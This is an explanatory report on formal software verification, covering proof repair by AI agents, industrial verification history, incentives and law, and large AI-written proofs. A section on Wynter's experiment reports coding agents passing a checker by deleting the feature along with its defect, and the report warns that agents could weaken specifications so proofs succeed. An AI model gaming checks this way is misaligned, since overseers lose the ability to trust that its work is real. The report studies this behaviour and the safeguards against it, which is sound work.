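A proof in a proof assistant often follows the text of the program. Suppose a program computes the last digit of a number, and its proof replaces the program's name with its definition, then simplifies the resulting formula. If a programmer moves the formula into a helper function, the program behaves as before, but the first step of the proof now produces a call to the helper. The simplifier doesn't replace that call with the helper's definition, so it makes no progress and the proof fails. A proof can also break if it relies on the names Rocq can automatically give to assumptions. *QED at Large* (2020) points out that a small change to a theorem may alter those names and break every later step that uses them.

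*How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (Mandiga and Li, 2026) measures how often this happens. Mandiga and Li made 458 edits to 185 small Lean programs, each of which Lean proved harmless, and then rechecked the old proofs without changing them. When an edit moved code into a helper function, only 4% of the human-written proofs still worked, compared with 13% to 27% of the proofs by three specialized AI models. In one of their examples, the last-digit program, the human-written proof failed, but a model's proof still worked because it left Lean to check that the old and new programs were the same by definition.

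Across all types of edits, the models' proofs survived 16 to 20 percentage points more often than human-written proofs of the same programs. This comparison covers only 21 to 25 short programs, and the people who wrote the proofs had not tried to make them durable.

A broken proof may also be very easy to repair. Mandiga and Li tried a set of predetermined repairs that change a single name in the proof. These fixed 51 of the 54 human-written proofs they could be applied to, and 58 of 85 model-written proofs. So the share of proofs that break is a poor measure of the work needed to keep them up to date.

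Reproving a large system after a change used to take a lot of work. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating system kernel (the core that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart) with about 8,700 lines of C. When its developers added a feature for replying to messages, reproving the kernel took around a person-year, according to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026). A 2013 review of seL4, which *QED at Large* quotes, found that verification "creates a powerful disincentive to changing the kernel".

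### Proof repair by AI agents

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) report the most detailed measurements of AI proof repair on a real system in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. They used AI agents to help verify xv6, a teaching kernel of 6,657 lines. Their theorem covers the individual bytes of the compiled kernel, which makes the proofs unusually fragile. Adding one line of code may cause the compiler to move most of the kernel to new addresses, which breaks every proof that mentions an address that changed. Kaashoek and Zeldovich doubt that human experts would be willing to repair the proofs after every compilation.

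The agents did so 26 times. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have timings for 25 of these updates:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Shortest update | 2 minutes |
| Median update | 35 minutes and 2 human prompts |
| Longest update | 12.2 hours |
| All 25 updates | 39.5 hours and 157 human prompts |
| Share of all agent time on the project | 1.8% |

Most of this work was mechanical, and the agents wrote scripts to make later updates easier. The longest update was an exception, because the kernel had gained a new check and its specification had to change too. Changes to the hardware model could also take a long time. One took 10.9 hours, partly because the proofs about memory needed revision.

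Half a day is far less than a person-year, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The seL4 team added a new feature, while most changes to xv6 were bug fixes and other small adjustments. The two people directing the agents had also designed the whole proof. A team that inherits a proof and wants to reorganize its program would be a harder test. The system in *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) automates more of the process. Tests expose a defect in a compiler, and an agent then repairs the compiler and updates its correctness proof.

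Easier repair may also change how people write proofs. The seL4 developers had to structure their proofs so that later repairs would be easier. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, suggests that this structure matters much less if an AI system can redo the proof. The AI agents that worked on xv6 replaced general-purpose proof steps with long, specialized ones that the computer can check faster. Human experts rely on the general steps to keep their work manageable, so the xv6 proofs would be hard to maintain without AI.

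Speed remains a constraint. A full check of the xv6 proofs takes about 81 minutes on a 24-core machine, while Facebook allowed 15 to 20 minutes for Infer. The agents later translated the proofs into Lean, where checking is about five times faster, which would bring the time close to Infer's. While working on a single proof, the agents use a tool that keeps the proof assistant's earlier results and rechecks only from the first changed line onward. Like Infer's summaries, this avoids repeating work on unchanged code.

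### When the reader is a coding agent

AI coding agents are increasingly the first to read the output of an analyzer or verifier, which makes several of the obstacles at Facebook and Google less important. An agent can start on an old bug without interrupting other work, and it can read through a hundred warnings without giving up. It could therefore make good use of a nightly list that people would ignore.

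*Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) tested how well agents use such results. Wynter planted 31 defects in 25 proposed changes to open-source projects. Most of them broke a project's own rules, for example by printing to the console from code that should not do so. Claude models of three sizes then tried to repair each change five times. In one setup they reviewed the change on their own, and in the other they received a commercial checker's report of where each violation was and what the repair should achieve. A repair counted only if all the defects were gone, the code compiled and the new feature was still there.

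| Model | Repaired alone | Repaired with checker | Feature removed, alone | Feature removed, with checker | Feature removed, deletion check off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% | 13 | 7 | 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% | 31 | 2 | 29 |
| Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% | 44 | 0 | 17 |

The last three columns show the number of runs, out of 125. With the checker, the medium model repaired twice as many changes as the largest model did without it, at about a fifth of the cost.

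The checker belongs to Wynter's own company, and it detected all 31 planted defects, which no tool would manage on ordinary code. It also had information that the agents mostly lacked, since many of the rules were not visible in the code. When the code alone revealed the defects, the agents repaired nearly all of them without help. The experiment shows that agents make good use of accurate and specific findings, but not how they would cope with a noisy analyzer. Dolcetti and colleagues also tested how models use such findings, by asking them to write C functions for 100 tasks. *ProdPilot* (2026) summarizes the result: the models were poor at noticing their own errors but repaired them well when given concrete findings from tests and a static analyzer.

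The agents also sometimes satisfied the checker by deleting the new feature along with its defect, which few human developers would try. The checker normally looks for deleted files and prompts the agent to restore them. When Wynter turned this function off, deletions became much more common. An agent whose task is to make a proof succeed could similarly remove the difficult code or weaken the specification. Someone has to prevent the agent from changing the code and the specification, or review every change to them.

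False alarms still matter with agents. People tend to ignore them, but an agent may act on one and alter correct code, and a person then has to review the edit. Wynter included five changes with no defects. Agents working alone usually edited them anyway, while agents with the checker, which reported nothing, left the code alone.

Formal verification has an advantage here, because the proof checker can reject an agent's bad edit without human review. Lean-zip, a data compression program written in Lean, comes with a proof that decompressing a compressed file always restores the original. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes how agents repeatedly rewrote the program to make it faster, and each new version had to pass the proof. In one benchmark it compressed 212 megabytes in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 for a program written in Rust, though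 other programs were faster. *FizzBuzz at the Frontier* (Gopinathan, 2026) applies the method to a children's counting game that programmers use for speed contests. The agents wrote 1,053 lines of assembly code and proved that every byte of the program's output is correct. Its slowest run was faster than the best run of the human record holder's program on the same machine.

In both projects, the proof made it safe to try changes that a careful engineer might have avoided. This is a reason to use verification besides wanting fewer bugs, and it could appeal to teams that never cared much about proofs. However, both programs are unusually easy to specify.

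People still made the main design decisions in these projects. Kaashoek and Zeldovich gave their agents 6,058 prompts over 102 days. Half of the prompts had 13 words or fewer, and the two researchers mostly used these to tell an agent what to prove next. They used the long prompts to choose which concepts the proof should use or to reject a concept an agent had proposed. The lean-zip proof guarantees that no data gets lost, but it doesn't determine how much extra memory is acceptable in return for speed.

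Developers may not want to hand over every decision that agents could make. In *To Copilot and Beyond*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) analyzed answers from 860 Microsoft developers about where they wanted help from AI. Many wanted to learn about quality problems earlier, while writing or changing code, because AI was producing code faster than they could review it. But they wanted to keep doing the work they felt accountable for, even where they thought AI could plausibly do it. The survey dates from July 2025, when coding agents were much weaker, so some developers may have changed their minds since.

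## Where formal verification was used before AI, and who demanded it

Before language models could write proofs, someone had to pay experts to write them, often for years. The company Galois still calls verified systems "rare, expensive, and mostly isolated from one another" in *Formal Verification Has Become Essential*. The main cases differ a good deal in who paid and what they wanted from the proof.

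### seL4 and CompCert began as research

The proof of seL4, a small operating system kernel, shows that the kernel's C code always does what its functional specification describes. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel cannot crash, write outside its arrays or get stuck in a call. seL4's developers at NICTA, an Australian research center, finished the proof in July 2009.

Writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and proving it correct took about 20. Nine of those 20 person-years went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (2014) puts the total at $362 per line of code, or roughly $3 million. Klein and colleagues estimated there that a second kernel would take 8 person-years including the proof, about twice what a standard cost model predicts for an ordinary kernel of this size.

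Klein and colleagues considered this cheap compared with certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for assessing product security at seven levels. Certification at the sixth level costs $1,000 per line of code by an industry rule of thumb, and even the seventh level does not require a formal link between the design and the code. But very few products need either level, so most software companies would compare the price with that of ordinary testing.

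According to the research article *seL4*, the step of the proof that connected the C code to a detailed design uncovered 160 bugs. Testing, early use and static analysis had found only 16 of them. Many of the 160 could have crashed the kernel or made it insecure. The Australian government funded NICTA, so taxpayers paid for most of this work.

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the compiled program behaves as its source code prescribes. Ordinary compilers sometimes mistranslate correct programs, so what has been proved about the source code may not hold for the compiled program. The French research bodies ANR and Inria funded the project, according to the encyclopedia article *CompCert*. Kästner, Barrho and colleagues (2018) report in *CompCert* that the proof took 100,000 lines and 6 person-years. The blog post *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives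 42,000 lines and 3 person-years, probably for an earlier version.

MTU, which makes diesel engines for the emergency generators of nuclear power plants, was an early industrial user. The company trusted its conventional compiler from long use, but new bugs kept turning up in it. MTU had to evaluate each bug, and sometimes change its code and review checklists. When the supplier ended standard support, MTU could pay the supplier to check old versions for newly found bugs, or pay to qualify a new version, but neither option satisfied MTU.

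CompCert also made the software faster. MTU had switched off all optimizations in its old compiler because they might introduce errors. With CompCert it could use optimizations, and the worst-case processor load fell by 28%. Kästner and colleagues include employees of MTU and of AbsInt, the company that sells CompCert, but the measurements are from MTU's real control software.

### Paris Metro line 14

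Line 14 of the Paris Metro opened in October 1998 with driverless trains. The supplier, Matra Transport, developed the safety-critical software with the B method. In this method, an engineer first writes an abstract model of what the software must guarantee, then adds detail in steps and proves that each version satisfies the one before. The last version is concrete enough for a tool to translate into ordinary code.

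Jean-Raymond Abrial, who devised the method, reports in *Formal Methods in Industry* (2006) that the engineers wrote about 115,000 lines of B, from which the tools generated 86,000 lines of Ada. An automatic prover handled about 92% of the 27,800 statements they had to prove, and the rest took 7.1 person-months of manual work. The proofs also replaced unit tests.

The program is about ten times as long as seL4, yet its manual proofs took a small fraction of the effort. Abrial's figure excludes the work of writing the models, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Matra's engineers also had an easier task because they designed the program for proof from the start and kept its logic simple, while seL4's developers had to deal with pointers, memory management and hand-optimized C.

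The only customer was RATP, the public company that runs the Metro. It had the expertise to ask for proofs because it had used formal methods in the 1980s to check the train control system of a suburban line. It also had a strong reason to want them, since it would have had to answer for any accident on line 14.

### How a proof earns credit in aviation

Aircraft manufacturers must convince a regulator that their software is safe, usually by following the standard DO-178C. It assigns software to levels from E, where a fault has no effect on safety, to A, where a fault can cause the loss of the aircraft. Software at higher levels must meet more objectives. Developers break the requirements for the whole program into low-level requirements for individual functions, write the code, and show that each stage follows from the one before.

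Normally they do much of this by testing the compiled program, and then measure which parts of the code the tests executed. A line that no test reaches may point to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that serves no purpose. Full coverage doesn't mean the program is correct, though. A few tests on a seven-element array can execute every line of the faulty binary search without causing an overflow.

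DO-333, a supplement published with DO-178C in 2011, allows formal verification to replace some of these tests. The analysis must be sound. Because a proof doesn't execute anything, coverage measurements no longer apply, and Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, describe four activities that take their place:

- The developers prove every requirement and justify each assumption, such as the range of values a sensor can deliver.
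- They check that the requirements are complete, so that every possible input has a specified output.
- They show that the outputs depend only on the inputs that the design intends.
- They look for code that corresponds to no requirement. DO-333 wants them to do this by review or by an analysis that is not formal.

Some tests remain compulsory, including those showing that the program works on the aircraft's actual computer. Developers must also show that what they proved about the source code still holds for the compiled program.

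Airbus was replacing tests with proofs in 2002, nine years before DO-333 gave credit for it. An engineer formally specifies what must hold before each C function runs and what the function must achieve. A tool called Caveat then tries to prove that the code meets this specification, and the engineer works on whatever it can't prove. Airbus used this technique, called unit proof, for parts of the critical software on the A380, A350 and A400M. The older standard had no rules for it, so Airbus had to negotiate approval with the authorities. Brown, Delseny and colleagues describe how an Airbus engineer later helped draft DO-333 with colleagues from NASA, the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and an engine control company.

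Airbus used formal verification mainly to save money. Aviation projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on all other development. Safety was a less pressing reason, because Moy and Ledinot knew of no deaths from wrongly implemented software requirements since the previous version of the standard came out in 1992. They report that unit proof takes less effort than unit testing, especially when the software changes and engineers have to repeat the checks. But they give no figures, and the authors include employees of Airbus and of companies that sell verification tools.

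Airbus used Astrée, a sound static analyzer based on abstract interpretation, for a different purpose, to check for errors such as overflow, division by zero and access outside an array. In 2003 it proved that the A340's main flight control software, 132,000 lines of C, had none of these errors. Souyris, Wiels and colleagues report in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* that Astrée can analyze programs of 500,000 lines with almost no false alarms. To achieve this, its developers had to specialize it for one family of control programs, whose code Airbus generates from diagrams. Few other companies have so much similar code.

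In 2009 Airbus was still validating Astrée for future projects, and Moy and Ledinot explain that Airbus did not treat such checks as a substitute for testing. However, *Obtaining DO-178C Certification Credits by Static Program Analysis* explains that DO-333 recognizes abstract interpretation as a formal method.

The CompCert compiler first earned credit in aviation at the beginning of 2026, for a computer on two regional aircraft, the ATR 42 and 72. Because CompCert preserves what developers have proved about the source code, those proofs can replace some tests of the compiled program, according to Aerospace Innovations' *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation*. The qualification was "a huge effort", according to CompCert's website, and came almost 18 years after the compiler's first public release in March 2008.

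Certification credit has not made proofs routine either. Pothon and Ochem (2025), in *AdaCore Technologies for Airborne Software*, note that the industry still has limited experience with replacing tests with formal analysis, 14 years after DO-333 allowed it. Approval depends on the project, and one auditor may want more justification than another. They wrote the guide for a company that sells formal analysis tools, so they had no reason to play down the method's success.

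### Companies that bear their own losses

Intel had no regulator to satisfy. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely discovered that its Pentium processor sometimes got divisions slightly wrong, because a table in the chip lacked five entries. Intel first offered replacements only to customers who could show they needed accurate results. After public protests it offered them to everyone and took a charge of $475 million, whereas a software company could have sent out a correction almost for free.

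Intel then invested heavily in formal verification of arithmetic. For the Core i7 processor, its engineers verified the entire unit that executes basic instructions and stopped measuring test coverage for it. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation* (Kaivola et al., 2009) puts the work at about 20 person-years. That is as much as the seL4 proof took, but Intel could spread the cost over millions of chips.

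Amazon Web Services rents out computers and storage, so it bears the consequences when its software loses data or fails. Its engineers have used the specification language TLA+ since 2011, according to *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*. They write a model of a system's design, and a program called a model checker explores every state the model can reach. In the database service DynamoDB, the model checker found an error that took a sequence of at least 35 steps to trigger, which testers would be very unlikely to hit on. Amazon has more than 100 models, according to the abstract of *TLA+ at AWS*, a talk at the TLA+ Conference.

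Code can be faulty even when its design is correct. In *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, Brooker and Desai describe how Amazon has since tried to narrow the gap between design and code. Many engineers struggled with TLA+, which looks more like mathematics than programming. Amazon therefore turned to P, an existing language in which engineers model a system as components that send each other messages, and has developed it further since 2019. The team behind the storage service S3 used P when it changed the service so that reads always return the latest data. Since 2023, Amazon has also used a tool that compares the logs of running systems with their P models.

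Amazon proves properties of actual code only where it considers the investment worthwhile, mainly at security boundaries. Its engineers have verified parts of Firecracker, which keeps customers' virtual machines apart, and Cedar, a language for specifying who may access what. The s2n proofs are another example.

As with lean-zip, formal methods have made some of Amazon's systems faster. A model of the Aurora database showed that a distributed transaction could finish after 1.5 network round trips instead of two. Engineers also rewrote the code for RSA, a common encryption method, to handle up to 94% more operations on Amazon's own processors, and proved the new version correct.

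Verified cryptography has spread further than any of these systems. Firefox began using code from HACL*, a library by researchers at Inria and Microsoft, in 2017. Google's Chrome browser uses code from Fiat Cryptography, a project at MIT, and the Linux kernel has taken code from both. The proofs show that the code computes the right mathematical function, and HACL* also has proofs that it doesn't misuse memory. Browser makers could adopt the code without writing or reading a proof, because they were replacing one short function with another that did the same job at least as fast.

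### A verifier for driver writers

Device drivers, the programs that let an operating system control hardware, caused 85% of reported Windows XP failures, according to one 2003 estimate. This was a problem for Microsoft because users tend to blame Windows for the crashes, even though hardware makers write most drivers.

Microsoft Research developed an engine called SLAM that checks whether a driver follows the rules for calling Windows. One rule is that a driver must release every lock it acquires, since otherwise other parts of the system may wait forever. Suppose a driver acquires a lock if a request contains data, and later releases it if the request contains data. SLAM works as follows:

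1. It starts with a very simple model of the driver that tracks the lock but ignores all other data.
2. In this model it finds a path that acquires the lock and never releases it.
3. It checks whether the real driver can follow this path. It can't, because the request would have to both contain data and be empty.
4. It adds the condition "the request contains data" to the model and tries again. This time every path releases the lock.

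If the path in step 3 had been possible, SLAM would have reported it as a bug. Microsoft packaged the engine with a set of rules and a model of Windows as Static Driver Verifier, and included it in the free kit for driver developers. Driver developers didn't have to write a specification. According to a paper by the tool's developers, fewer than 4% of the warnings were false by 2010, which is well within Google's limit for code review.

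Companies that wanted Microsoft to certify their drivers for Windows Server also had to submit a log of the tool's results. This requirement put the tool on the top rung of the ladder of adoption, at least on paper.

Microsoft removed Static Driver Verifier from the driver kit for the 2024 version of Windows 11 and made CodeQL, which searches code for patterns that developers describe in queries, its main static analyzer for drivers. CodeQL is more general but offers weaker guarantees. It replaced Static Driver Verifier even though the verifier raised few false alarms, needed no specifications from developers and was used in certification.

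### Conditions for adoption

| Case | What the proofs establish | Known cost | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | The C code meets its functional specification | About 20 person-years | Australian government |
| CompCert | Compiled code behaves like its source | 3 to 6 person-years | French research bodies |
| Metro line 14 | The safety-critical code follows its abstract model | 7.1 person-months for the manual proofs | Supplier, under contract to RATP |
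| Airbus unit proof | C functions meet their low-level requirements | No figures, but less than unit testing | Airbus |
| Intel Core i7 | The execution unit handles instructions correctly | About 20 person-years | Intel |
| Amazon's models | The design has no errors within the limits of the model | No figures | Amazon |
| Browser cryptography | Short functions compute the right result | No figures | Mostly research groups |
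| Static Driver Verifier | Drivers follow certain rules for calling Windows | No figures | Microsoft |

Failure would have been expensive in all these cases, but so would failure in a lot of software that has no proofs. Least Authority audits the security of cryptocurrency wallets and similar programs, where an error can immediately cost users their money. Even so, the company's *The Growing Use of Formal Verification in Software Security Audits* (2026) explains that proofs about the deployed code are rarely feasible in an audit of a few weeks. Clients often have no precise specification, and their code is still changing. The company uses formal tools mainly to find bugs.

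Small, stable code helps formal verification, but the Metro Line 14 software was neither very small nor simple to develop, and Amazon changes its services all the time. When the code was large or changed often, the proofs usually covered less of its behavior. For example, Amazon models its designs, and Static Driver Verifier checked a fixed list of rules. Line 14 is the main exception, but its developers had to write their whole program in an unusual way.

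A single accountable buyer was decisive for the Metro, but browser cryptography adopted formal verification without one. Credit from a certifier mattered to MTU and Airbus, while Intel and Amazon used formal verification without it. The slow uptake of DO-333 shows that such credit isn't enough to make a whole industry change its methods.

A better predictor is whether whoever pays for the proof also benefits from it. Intel avoided another recall, Airbus saved on testing, and Amazon got faster and more reliable services. The two research projects don't fit this pattern because the public paid for the expensive part, and later users only had to decide whether to adopt the result. These cases are also mostly successes. Companies that tried verification and gave up rarely publish their reasons, so the cases can't show how often the same conditions didn't lead to adoption.

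### What surveys say about the barriers

Surveys reach more projects, though mostly through people who already know the field. Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues collected data on 62 industrial projects for *Formal Methods* (2009). Respondents thought formal methods had improved quality in 92% of the projects. They reported lower costs in 37% and higher costs in 7%, and many couldn't tell. These answers are probably not typical, because people with a successful project are more likely to respond. If they were typical, it would be hard to explain why so few companies use formal methods.

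*The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol) surveyed 130 experts, most of them academics. About seven in ten said that engineers' lack of training limits industrial use. Roughly two-thirds blamed academic tools that nobody maintains professionally, and a similar share blamed poor fit with industrial development processes. *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (Gleirscher and Marmsoler, 2020) surveyed 216 people, including many practitioners. They wanted to use formal methods more than they had before, but found them hard to use. Their main concerns were whether the methods could handle large systems and whether staff had the skills.

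Brooker and Desai describe similar obstacles at Amazon, though without survey data. They cite steep learning curves, the need for specialists, and academic tools that are awkward to use. They expect AI assistants to help by writing models and specifications for developers who don't know the notation.

If skills are the main barrier, AI could remove much of it. But a shortage of skills can also result from low demand, because companies train people in methods they intend to use and universities respond to what employers want. None of these surveys sampled the managers who decide whether to pay for a proof, and they might have answered differently.

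### Who pays and who bears the loss

Companies that wrote desktop software had little to lose from a crash, because the loss fell on the user. Ferrara and colleagues point out that the user usually lost some data at most, so reliability seemed less important than in embedded software.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect. A company sells a program that has a 1% chance each year of a serious failure. The failure would cost customers $500 million and the company $10 million in lost business. A proof that rules out the failure costs $2 million, and the program will be in use for ten years.

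- The customers' expected loss is $5 million a year, or $50 million over ten years.
- The company's expected loss is $100,000 a year, or $1 million over ten years.

The proof's value to customers is 25 times its price, but the company would lose $1 million by paying for it. If AI cut the price to $200,000, the company would gain $800,000 and might buy the proof without a change in the law. Cheaper proofs can therefore partly make up for weak incentives, but they don't help if the company's own expected loss is close to zero.

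A careful producer has trouble charging extra for a verified program, because customers can rarely tell a reliable program from an unreliable one before they buy it. Ross Anderson made this argument about security in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001). There are also many customers, and each would prefer that someone else paid for the verification. Some don't care much about bugs at all, as Coverity's salespeople found.

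The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 had much the same structure. CrowdStrike, which sells security software that runs inside Windows, sent out a data file that made its driver read past the end of an array, and about 8.5 million computers crashed. Insurance analysts at Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest US companies at $5.4 billion. Delta Air Lines put its own losses at about $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyers argued that the contract limited the company's liability to Delta to less than $10 million. A verifier can check for out-of-bounds reads without a functional specification. Microsoft had certified the driver, but the certification did not cover the faulty file, which CrowdStrike sent out later.

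### What the law requires

The EU is shifting some of these costs to manufacturers. Its Cyber Resilience Act, which entered into force in December 2024, covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. Its duties start in stages:

| From | What applies |
|---|---|
| June 11, 2026 | Rules for the organizations that assess products |
| September 11, 2026 | Manufacturers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents. They must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours |
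| December 11, 2027 | Manufacturers must assess security risks, sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, keep a list of software components, and provide security updates, normally for at least five years |

Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Most manufacturers may assess their own products, but certain important or critical products need an outside assessment.

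The act calls for regular tests and reviews but does not require proofs, and it has no counterpart to DO-333 that would let a manufacturer replace some tests with a proof. A manufacturer could include a proof in the product's technical documentation, but a good test report may serve just as well. Technical standards under the act could change this, because a manufacturer that follows an officially recognized standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The ban on known vulnerabilities may encourage verification less than it seems, since a company that looks harder for bugs will know about more of them.

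The EU's new Product Liability Directive deals more directly with losses. It applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and explicitly counts software as a product. People can claim compensation for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. But businesses can't use it to recover their own losses, so an airline in Delta's position would still have to rely on its contract or other law.

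Sector rules come closer to requiring proofs. The European railway software standard "highly recommends" formal methods at its two highest safety levels, so a supplier that doesn't use them has to justify the alternative. DO-178C accepts proofs but doesn't require them. The highest Common Criteria level requires formal verification of a product's design, but general product law doesn't oblige companies to seek that level. In the United States, the White House's cybersecurity office recommended formal methods in a 2024 report, but the report created no legal duty.

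No general software law in force in the EU or the United States appears to require a machine-checked proof. Customers, including public buyers like RATP, can still require one by contract, and regulators can accept one in place of other evidence.

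## What AI has done to the cost of proofs

### Kleppmann's argument

Before AI, most software had no proofs because proving it correct would have cost more than its bugs did. Kleppmann starts from this point in the December 2025 post predicting that formal verification will become mainstream. For seL4, Kleppmann calculates that each line of C required 23 lines of proof and half a person-day of work. Perhaps a few hundred people in the world could write such proofs, though Kleppmann calls this figure a wild guess.

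Kleppmann's main premise was that within a few years language models would write proofs without expert help. In 2025 they still needed that help. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes how Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, completed many complex proof steps by itself but needed a "project manager" to guide it through the whole job.

In 2024, mathematicians began a multi-year project to write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented a complete one, which Claude wrote in 11 days, working largely autonomously. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Claude could follow a published argument, and the theorem doesn't change, whereas developers edit their programs often. Still, a model can evidently write a very long proof without an expert working alongside it.

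Kleppmann also argues that it doesn't matter if a model makes things up, because the proof checker rejects every invalid proof and the model can try again. This is an advantage over AI-written bug reports, which curl's maintainers have to read one by one. But a proof checker can't reject a valid proof of a useless theorem. In *Formalizing CPython* (2026), Andrews and Zhang had AI agents write proofs about the program that runs almost all Python code. After the first attempt, fewer than half of the functions they checked passed review.

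Kleppmann also argues that AI increases demand for proofs. AI produces a lot of code, and he would rather have a machine-checked proof that the code is correct than a human review. Nobody would then need to read the code, just as few programmers read what their compiler produces.

This part seems weaker. A proof can replace a review only if the specification covers everything the reviewer would have looked for. A team that can't keep up with reviews could also have another model review the code, or ship it unread and fix whatever breaks. Kleppmann notes that users bear the consequences of bugs, which makes shipping unread code more attractive to the developer than it should be.

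### Fuzz tests turned into theorems

The largest project so far is Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a collaboration with the startup Theorem. Its authors include Dino Distefano, who worked on Infer at Facebook, and Nickolai Zeldovich, who worked on the xv6 proofs.

The project started from fuzz tests. A fuzz test is a small program, or harness, that passes arbitrary bytes to a library. A tool runs the harness with millions of random inputs and checks for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for open-source software. Fuzzing finds many bugs, but it can't try every input. There are 2^80 possible ten-byte inputs, and trying them all at a million per second would take about 38 billion years.

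Anthropic and Theorem replaced the random inputs with a proof about all of them:

1. They compiled each harness and its library into a single program for RISC-V, a comparatively simple processor design.
2. They turned what the fuzz test checks into a theorem. For every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that a programmer has written into the code).
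3. Claude wrote a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checked it.
4. When Claude found a bug along the way, it patched the code.

Within a few weeks, Anthropic had theorems for 239 harnesses, or entry points, in 123 libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs have about 180 million lines, which is about 750,000 per entry point. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

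The specifications took very little work, because other people had already written the fuzz tests and "does not crash" is a generic property. Static analyzers have the same advantage. But such a theorem doesn't guarantee much. A binary search that always returns "not found" never crashes, so it would pass. Claude also proved one much stronger result, that the zlib compression code in the Linux kernel follows the published standard for its data format.

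The size limit can matter too. Suppose a harness treats its input as an array of 32-bit integers and runs the faulty binary search on it. An input under 64 MB holds fewer than 17 million integers, so low + high stays below 34 million and cannot overflow. The theorem is true, and Claude could prove it with the bug still in the code. Few people will need to read an XML file larger than 64 MB, but some programs handle far more data.

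The proofs also assume a simplified computer that runs one thread, has a fixed amount of memory and follows a model of Linux. The programs use musl, a small version of the C standard library. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with another version, glibc. The proofs therefore don't cover the compiled programs that most people use, but they are good evidence about the source code, because most errors in it would probably show up on all these processors.

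Zellic, a security company, and its partner V12 are trying to close this gap for x86. An example from Leip shows why x86 is harder. On the processor Zellic and V12 chose, glibc's function for comparing two pieces of text has 316 instructions, including 45 jumps, while the musl version for RISC-V has 14, including 4 jumps. They started the project in mid-September 2026 and published their first proof about a complete program on October 30. The proof assumes one specific processor and does not rule out a crash while glibc is starting up.

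Much of this work only has to be done once, because later proofs can reuse the proof checker and the model of the processor. So the next program should take less work to verify than the first.

It is hard to tell how widely the method will apply. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), Carlini, Cheng and colleagues mention that Anthropic regularly tests its models on roughly 7,000 entry points from OSS-Fuzz. The 239 entry points with proofs amount to about 3% of that number. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for targets that Claude could not prove, which the 239 do not include.

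### A proof about Signal's encryption

Less than three weeks later, Google DeepMind published proofs of much stronger properties for a single program. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, describe how AI agents verified parts of libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the messaging app Signal. They proved these properties:

- Handshake secrecy means that an eavesdropper cannot learn the key that two people agree on when they start a conversation.
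- Authentication means that an attacker cannot pose as either of them.
- Forward secrecy means that an attacker who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages.
- Post-compromise security means that the conversation becomes secure again some time after such a theft.

Even if a protocol's design has all these properties, a coding error can break them in the implementation. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, no one before them had connected such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used cryptographic protocol. Like Anthropic, they worked with compiled code, but theirs was for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM architecture used in most phones.

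A person guided one agent in writing the specifications in Lean, and other agents then searched for proofs on their own. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the approved specification, so an agent could not succeed by proving something easier. The agents also had to leave the code unchanged, so they could not delete a difficult feature, which some agents did in Wynter's experiment.

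The work on Signal took five people four weeks, or 20 person-weeks, compared with about 20 person-years for seL4. This excludes the cost of running the models, and the Signal proofs cover only selected security properties, while the seL4 proof covers everything in the kernel's functional specification.

The proofs also leave out much of Signal. The agents verified a test program for one-to-one conversations, not the whole library, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out. VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) lists further exclusions: group chats, the Android and iOS apps, key generation, and side-channel attacks, which exploit clues such as how long a computation takes. Some of these omissions are serious. If an attacker could predict the keys, the encryption would be useless even if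 the rest of it were correct.

| Project | What the proof establishes | Human effort or duration | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, 2009 | A kernel meets its functional specification | About 20 person-years | 200,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, 2026 | A mathematical theorem | 11 days, with little human help | 13 million |
| OSS-Fuzz libraries, 2026 | 239 entry points don't crash on inputs under 64 MB | A few weeks | About 180 million |
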